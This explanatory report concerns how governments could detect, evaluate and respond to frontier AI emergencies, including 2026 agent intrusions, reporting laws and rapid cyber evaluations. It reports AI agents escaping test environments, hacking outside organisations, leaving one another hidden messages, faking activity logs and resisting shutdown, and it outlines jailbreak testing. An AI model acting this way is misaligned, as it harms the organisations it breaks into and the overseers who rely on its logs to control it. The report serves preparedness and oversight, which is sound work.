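# Government technical readiness for a sudden frontier AI crisis

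## What is a sudden frontier AI crisis, and what does it demand of a government?

A sudden frontier AI crisis is an emergency that arises from one of the most capable AI models and leaves a government hours or days to respond. A company might release a model that turns out to give usable help with biological weapons, or a foreign intelligence service might steal a model from the company that built it. An AI system might also start acting outside its operators' control. Officials then have to work out what has happened and respond, while a private company holds most of the relevant knowledge.

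The idea that governments should prepare for such events as they do for other disasters took shape in 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. Its approach came from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where people prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. That September, an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

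Two government bodies come up constantly in this subject. In Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body that moved into the Cabinet Office under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, tests leading models before and after their release and informs policymakers about the risks. In the United States similar work falls to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which went by the name CAISI from June 2025 until 2026 and was the US AI Safety Institute before that. (NIST is the department's standards agency.)

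### Models, weights and the machines they run on

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write a letter, find a bug in a program and operate a computer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The frontier moves as models improve, so an official list of frontier models goes out of date quickly.

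A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The model consists of layers of small processing units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without training it again.

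The computers are usually in data centres. Some developers own their computers and others rent them from cloud companies. A user's question is sent to a data centre, where chips combine it with the weights to produce an answer, which is sent back. A popular model runs as many copies at once, so switching it off means stopping every copy, and the people able to do that are employees of the developer or the cloud company. Many models now also run as agents. The developer or user gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and lets it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent may run in one country while acting on computers in another.

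How well a released model can be controlled depends largely on whether the developer has kept the weights to itself. If it has, users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. The developer can monitor those requests, close accounts, tighten the safeguards for all users at once, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its users run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do, and they can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Sites that host the files can remove them, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly.

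The best open-weight models also trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to 2025 evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*. An ability that alarms officials in a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable one fairly soon.

### Three kinds of emergency

**Dangerous release.** Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new model on a Monday. The company's tests had shown that the model could provide extensive information about pathogens, so it trained the model to refuse questions about them. On Thursday, a student posts a cheap method for removing the refusals, and the model begins to answer those questions with advice that works.

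The company's scientists were the first to know the important facts, since they knew what the model could do without its safeguards. The student knows the rest of the facts. In a similar scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some of the company's scientists argue against the release and lose. A government without contacts inside the company learns of the problem from the internet, when the public does.

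Whether anyone can reverse the event depends on how the model was released. A company that had kept the weights private could withdraw the model the same afternoon, but it could not take back answers already given. Once the weights are public, officials have to rely on other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

**Weight theft.** Suppose an engineer with legitimate access copies a model's weights to a rented server in small pieces over two weeks, and the security team notices the odd traffic only after the engineer has copied the last piece. The engineer is the first to know of the theft. The developer's security staff are probably next, unless a foreign state is behind the theft and an intelligence agency has already detected signs of the plan.

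Once thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can undo the copying. Wasil and colleagues concluded that a government would have few options left after a theft and should put most of its effort into prevention. Thieves can remove the model's safeguards, and they have none of a company's commercial or legal reasons for caution. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but thefts may have gone undisclosed because thieves have strong reasons to keep them secret and victims have some reasons too. The same report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

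**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system operates outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Suppose a developer assigns an agent to speed up its experiments. The agent runs short of computing power and finds a password in an old file. It then rents servers from another company and starts copies of itself there, and an accountant questions the bill the next morning.

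The first evidence of a crisis is in the developer's logs, but the developer may not be reading them, and an outside victim may notice sooner. In a case from July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke free of their constraints and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would help them do well on a test. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI publicly confirmed the following Tuesday that its models were responsible. According to DW, Hugging Face said it had suspected a frontier laboratory because the attacking agent was so sophisticated. An official who relied on public statements would therefore have known for five days that an autonomous agent had attacked a company, without knowing whose agent it was.

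Whether a loss of control can be reversed depends on how far the system has spread. People can switch off the machines if every copy runs on a known one, but once copies have reached unknown machines, nobody can be sure that all of them have been shut down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

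Experts still disagree about how likely the severe form is. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence predated the Hugging Face intrusion. In July, according to Rudaw, a scientific panel advising the United Nations found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

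One emergency can also turn into another. In Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, a foreign power uses the stolen model to build stronger ones without adequate safeguards, then loses control of them.

### What officials have to do, in order

Wasil and colleagues divided the work into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. For the acute phase of an AI crisis, it helps to divide the work into six narrower tasks: notice, evaluate, check the developer's account, advise, act and recover.

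Someone in government has to recognise a crisis from signs that can look minor, such as a forum post, a strange cloud bill or a phone call from a worried employee. Wasil and colleagues describe two officials who have the information but lack the knowledge to use it. A junior official receives a credible warning and does not know whom to tell, and a senior official hears that a model is rapidly speeding up AI research and cannot see why that is a security matter.

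The next step is evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A quick test tends to make a dangerous model look safer than it is, because the tester has not yet found the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out its full ability. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which makes a result that shows no danger harder to trust. Evaluation requires knowledge of many subjects. The American taskforce for testing national security risks draws on the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

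Meanwhile, the developer will be giving its own account of how many copies are running, what the logs show, and whether its engineers have closed the gap. It may be honest but mistaken, or it may have commercial reasons to downplay the problem. To check the account, officials need to know which records to ask for and need people who can read them.

Somebody then has to advise the minister or president who will decide. The choices might include leaving the model running while monitoring it, cutting its access to the internet, or shutting it down. The adviser has to estimate whether each measure would work and what it would disrupt, since hospitals or banks may depend on the same model. The government could do too little or too much, and a needless shutdown does harm and makes the next warning less credible.

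Carrying out the decision also takes technical work. An order to a cloud company has to identify the right accounts and machines. If engineers wipe a server too early, they destroy evidence of where else the system spread. If they shut down only the copies they know about, others may keep running. Recovery means searching for remaining copies, repairing systems that the agent or its users damaged, restoring services, and evaluating the model again before deciding whether it may run.

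These tasks overlap. A minister will want advice before the evaluators have finished, because the situation changes while they work. People keep downloading weights for as long as they stay on a public site, and an AI agent keeps working through the night. For the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency, Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government stop the system from being developed further, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. The government cannot do any of this on time if it first has to find out which data centre holds the model and whom to call there.

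In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to assess how much a competent government could improvise in an AI crisis. They listed 65 abilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against invented scenarios. They judged that all but one of the 13 needed preparation in advance. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Biological and cyber emergencies looked somewhat easier because existing institutions could take on part of the work.

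The research team made these ratings itself, with at most two for each ability, and considers the results tentative. The general direction is still easy to believe, because a government can summon experts over a weekend but can hardly build secure test equipment or a working relationship with a developer in that time.

### Readiness, authority and will

Technical readiness means having the people, equipment, access and practised procedures to carry out the six tasks. Legal authority is the right to demand information and give binding orders. Political will is leaders' willingness to use that right in time. A government can easily have one of these without the others, though people discussing AI emergencies often conflate them.

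Reporting laws are giving governments authority before they are ready to use it. The EU's AI Act has required reports of serious incidents since August 2026. A Californian reporting law has applied since January 2026, and one in New York will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can trace the cause of the incident, contain it and repair the damage. An office that cannot do those things is entitled to the reports but can do little about them.

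The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The comparison used only public information, so it would miss any secret capacity in intelligence agencies.

CAISI has the opposite gap. It has a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which is the skill an emergency calls for. But its work with developers rests on voluntary agreements, and the duties that NIST lists for it don't include the power to make a company hand over a model or switch one off. In a crisis, another part of government would have to supply that power.

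A government can lack the will to act even when the other two are in place. For example, a country's testers might establish by Tuesday that a model gives real help with a pathogen, and its law might allow the government to suspend any model that poses a "serious" danger. The minister's advisers could still be arguing on Friday about whether the evidence shows a danger that counts as serious. Mengesha and colleagues note that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

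A government can also prepare for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for it. Those preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19.

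## How would a government learn that a crisis had begun?

A government can learn of an AI emergency in six ways. The developer may report it, either because the law requires it or voluntarily. A victim or a rival company may raise the alarm, or a worried employee may do so. An intelligence agency may detect signs of it, or officials may notice it themselves, on their own networks or while testing a model.

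During the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The harm was small compared with the emergencies that planners worry about, but the cases are dated, so it is possible to trace how long the news took to travel and where it was held up.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to notice the attack. OpenAI (2026) later explained that its agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

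The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity inside its own network, which at first seemed unrelated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected the events on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored elsewhere and found login credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. OpenAI went public on 21 July, though Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May.

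Law enforcement therefore knew of the attack within days. The White House was following the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). California's attorney general announced an investigation, and state legislators held a hearing on 10 August. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry by 10 September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). All of this came after Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems.

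Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. As far as the published record shows, the agency did not notice. The agent retrieved non-public files as well as public ones, though the government later said that the agent had reached no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

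OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed the address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September, after a weekend, the agency's security team confirmed the weakness in the website. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, on the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of press reports.

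The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The breach was public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

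The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for roughly eight weeks, then took another four to tell anyone in Australia. Its message took a further nine days to get from a public inbox to the officials who needed it. OpenAI said it waited four weeks because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but it has conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Earlier in September, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

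After OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. About a week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Officials who relied on public announcements learned of the May intrusions months late. The security start-up Irregular was running the tests in both the Google and Meta cases. Its spokesperson attributed the Meta episode to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

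### What each channel can pick up

A developer that volunteers information can give a government more detail than anyone else, because it holds the logs. It can't report what it has not noticed, though, and it will often want to finish investigating first. Companies had not promised much in advance, either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, reviewed what the leading developers had committed to. OpenAI described incident response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem, but the institute found no serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. (Whether officials can believe what a developer does tell them is a matter for a later section.)

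A competent victim may understand an incident sooner than the model's developer. Hugging Face published its account within days of the intrusion, while OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to understand what its own agents had done. But a victim sees only the part of an event that touches its own machines, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at the weekend. Victims also give little early warning when weights are stolen or a model gives advice on pathogens, because the first people harmed might not appear for months. Another company that tests the model can sometimes raise the alarm before anyone is hurt. An Amazon report on Anthropic's Fable 5 played a part in the June 2026 order discussed in a later section.

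Employees can warn of something that has not happened yet, such as a decision to release a model over the safety team's objections. Since January 2026, California has protected some of them, described by CalMatters (2025) as those whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The accountant in the previous section, who questions a bill for rented servers, would probably not be protected. This kind of warning arrives only when one person finds the courage to give it, and it may come without documents.

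Intelligence agencies have the best chance of detecting a crisis that begins with theft by a foreign state, because people have to plan a theft and may talk or write to each other while they do. Loss of control involves no human plotters, so an agency may detect nothing until the AI system reaches a network the agency monitors. In the published accounts of the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, intelligence agencies either learned of the intrusions from others or are not mentioned.

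Officials could also detect a crisis themselves. Services Australia has a security centre that works round the clock, but nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that the centre spotted the June breach before OpenAI's email. In the United States, an outside research lab, Transluce, announced that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

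Government testing can show ministers what kind of incident to expect, but not when it will happen. UK AISI had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and found it increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. Government testers may also never see a model that its developer keeps for internal research, as OpenAI did with the model that led the attack.

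### Would a reporting law have helped?

Legal duties to report are meant to cover some of these gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53), New York and Illinois. New York's duty does not begin until January 2027. The EU has its own rules.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
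|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four types of "critical safety incident", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's | 72 hours | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
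| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

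SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The law firm O'Melveny lists four types: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury; a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A California Assembly analysis of the bill explains a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and hurt nobody, the theft would not trigger a report.

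The Hugging Face attack did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and according to Mission Local the law's category for deceptive behaviour excludes incidents during an evaluation. The Anthropic and Meta intrusions also fell outside the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

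The Medicare breach would also have fallen outside California's definition of a reportable incident, since the agent took files from a statistics website and injured no one. Under a broader definition, a company that knew of the breach by 12 August would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, or until about 27 August. That is two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's government. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as those with whom California may share it, but not Australia.

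If New York's law had been in force and had covered the breach, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 15 August and saved nearly four weeks. The break-in did too little damage to fit the EU's definition of a serious incident. On a generous reading, the code of practice's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied. EU officials would then have known by 17 August, but they would still have had to tell the Australian government.

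As written, none of the three laws would have shortened the thirteen-week delay, though a much broader version could have cut it by up to four weeks. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the first eight weeks, because OpenAI itself did not yet know. Better monitoring by OpenAI would have helped during that period. Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay inside its own government, which it could have fixed with a staffed contact point that developers knew about.

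One provision of SB 53 does bear on the earlier stage. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill text published by Sidley, another law firm. The 2026 intrusions came largely from models in internal use or testing. An official who had read such a summary might at least have known which company's agents could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

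California's AI rules are changing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new AI safety regulations. He signed further AI measures on 30 September.

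### Warning signs of loss of control

Most of these channels carry news of something that has already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wants governments and companies to look for earlier signs, with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of serious threats. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, deception, manipulation of users or operators, resistance to shutdown or correction, taking resources without permission, skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The first three are forms of dishonesty, while the last two are faults that can develop without any concealment.

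Analysts would collect documented cases of these behaviours and place the situation on a scale. Level 0 is normal operation, with no signs anywhere. Above it are five levels of warning:

1. The signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
3. Multiple incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across different deployments.
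4. Incidents are widespread, three or more signs come together in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
5. Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and there is large-scale harm with few options for containing it.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents broke into a real company, and they left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an independent review by METR, a research non-profit. Taking resources and deceiving operators are two of the seven signs. Breaking into a company to pass a test could well count as a third, pursuit of the wrong goal. Three signs would put the case at Level 4 if meeting one of that level's conditions is enough. The lower levels depend on a line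 between research and real use, and an agent that escapes its test environment crosses that line. A duty officer would also need to know what to do at each level, but the institute left specific countermeasures to later publications.

The institute also claims that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantly, as models come to influence more social and economic decisions. This is a forecast, and the institute acknowledged that there was not yet hard evidence on the potential for loss of control. The events of 2026 partly fit the forecast. OpenAI saw irregular activity in May and its agents gained unauthorised internet access in June or July, but the worst of the attack on Hugging Face then took a weekend.

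Planning for sudden events is still useful if a crisis builds up slowly, because a government that misses the first two months will have the same few hours in which to act. But if the signs are there for months, some of the effort should go into tracking them. A few analysts who compare this month's incidents with last month's could give a government more time than a faster emergency line would. Gradual change also makes it harder to decide when to act, because no single day's evidence may justify waking a minister, and people get used to each new normal. The claim about a slow build-up applies only to loss of control, and a developer can still publish dangerous weights in an afternoon.

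### Near misses and the problem of noise

Analysts can track gradual change only if they hear about small events as well as large ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. This is a working definition, because experts had not agreed on one by July 2025.

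The obvious objection is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and any developer that searches on that scale will find many agents behaving slightly oddly. A company that fears a fine has an incentive to report everything and leave the government to sort through it. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Medicare email is some evidence for the worry. It was the first notice of its kind in Australia, and it arrived as one more message about a "security vulnerability" in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

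Serious accidents are too rare for a government to learn much by waiting for them. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The Irregular cases show what a government could do with such detail. One contractor was running tests for several developers, and at least two of them had trouble with the same test environment. An office that received the first report could have telephoned the contractor's other clients that day. Without such an office, each developer could easily treat its own incident as a one-off.

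The amount of noise depends a good deal on what triggers a report. SB 53 mostly doesn't require one until there has been an injury, which is late. A rule that covered every anomaly would produce the flood of reports that its critics fear. A more workable trigger might be an agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission. An engineer can usually establish whether that happened without guessing at future harm, and the Hugging Face, Medicare, Anthropic, Meta and Google cases would all qualify. Together they involved perhaps twenty outside systems, which a small office could handle. Lesser anomalies could go into a monthly summary for analysts who look for trends.

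The government would still have to sort the reports it received. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that California still faces in carrying out SB 53. Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI can do much of the reading. Its security system found the intrusion by using language models to pick real signals out of daily noise. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so its engineers switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A government office that planned to sort reports this way would need to install and vet such a model before the first urgent report arrived.

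## How quickly can officials evaluate a model they have never seen?

If officials already have the tests and computers ready, they can get a rough picture of an unfamiliar model within a day and usable answers to some questions within three days. Governments' published evaluations have taken longer. The two quickest of 2026 appeared six and seven days after the companies announced their models, and a fuller one took three weeks. The testers were not responding to an emergency, so they could probably have gone faster.

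Most of the public record concerns hacking, partly because a computer can score the results. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to break into and then take over completely. UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

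### The government tests of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April. UK AISI had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and had been running the same tests on models since 2023, so it could immediately see how far this one had advanced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

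*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control systems range that the April version had failed to finish.

CAISI's published evaluations from 2026 deal mainly with Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In the summer it evaluated a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It then worked with UK AISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

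The Kimi test had the most useful timing. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported on 23 July, while the company could still have decided to withhold the weights. Working this quickly meant a narrower test. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of hacking tests, and they reported nothing on biology.

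In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Model | Tester | Timing | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Announced 7 April, results 13 April | Capture-the-flag challenges; 10 runs on The Last Ones | 73% success on expert-level challenges; 3 of 10 runs completed |
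| Newer version of Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Results in mid-May | 10 runs on each of two ranges | 6 of 10 on The Last Ones; 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Tested in April, results 1 May | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Released 16 June, results 8 July | Nine ability benchmarks, plus safeguard and security tests | Hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
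| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Released 16 July, results 23 July | 41 exploit tasks; 10 runs on The Last Ones | No complete exploits; 1 of 10 runs completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Results 1 December | 12 runs on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs completed |

CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but its tests of their successors have overtaken those results.

### The steps and how long they take

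Testers first need access to the model. For a closed model, that depends on the developer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share one. For the most revealing tests, the developer also has to switch off the extra filters that block dangerous requests, which a willing company could do the same day.

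Officials don't need anyone's permission to evaluate an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using the developer's service. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A hurried team might skip that check, but a badly configured model looks less capable than it is.

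Somebody then has to turn the minister's question, "Is it dangerous?", into one that a test can answer. For example, could a person with no training use this model to break into a poorly defended hospital network, if they could not have done so with the models available last week? This question specifies an attacker, a target and a comparison. OpenAI's safety rules give a stricter example, in which a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Agreeing on the question takes an hour or two, and testers who skip this step may spend a weekend measuring the wrong thing.

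Automated tests take hours. The tester runs the model as an agent, with tools and a fixed budget, on many tasks at once. CAISI uses Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI. One of CAISI's main hacking tests is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can.

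CAISI combines scores from different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models, then plots them on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

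DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. This method suits an emergency because testers already know how hard the old tasks are and can give a new model a provisional place on the scale after a single batch. CAISI did that with Kimi K3, using only the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and accepted a wider margin of error.

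Elicitation takes days or weeks and has no natural end. Small details of the setup can affect the results. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) matters more. Mythos Preview was still improving when UK AISI stopped its range runs at 100 million tokens. Testers can also train an open-weight model further on the kind of task they are worried about.

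Hacking experts can read an agent's logs within a day, but they can't build a new cyber range in a week, so in a crisis a government will have only the ranges it built beforehand. The Zero Energy range took five months to build (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

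Biology and chemistry evaluations take longer because a person has to mark the answers. CAISI's quick biology test recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which predates every model in the table, compared models' written laboratory protocols in bacteriology, virology and chemistry with the work of PhD-level experts. An on-call panel could do a small version of this comparison in two or three days. To find out whether the advice would help beginners, researchers have to watch them work in a laboratory, which takes weeks at least.

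Testers can do a first check of safeguards in an afternoon. CAISI put 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, then repeated them with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without announcing a bad purpose, it never refused. (CAISI's test of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 belongs with the June 2026 order, in a later section.)

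CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, which would be the version to test first in an emergency. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data as well as training models to refuse. UK AISI found in October 2026 that leaving it out worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the effect.

Testers can quickly compare a new model with existing ones if they have kept their old results. This comparison also makes the rest of the evaluation useful to a minister, because a model that gives no more help than one people could download for free last month doesn't change much.

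### An illustrative 72 hours

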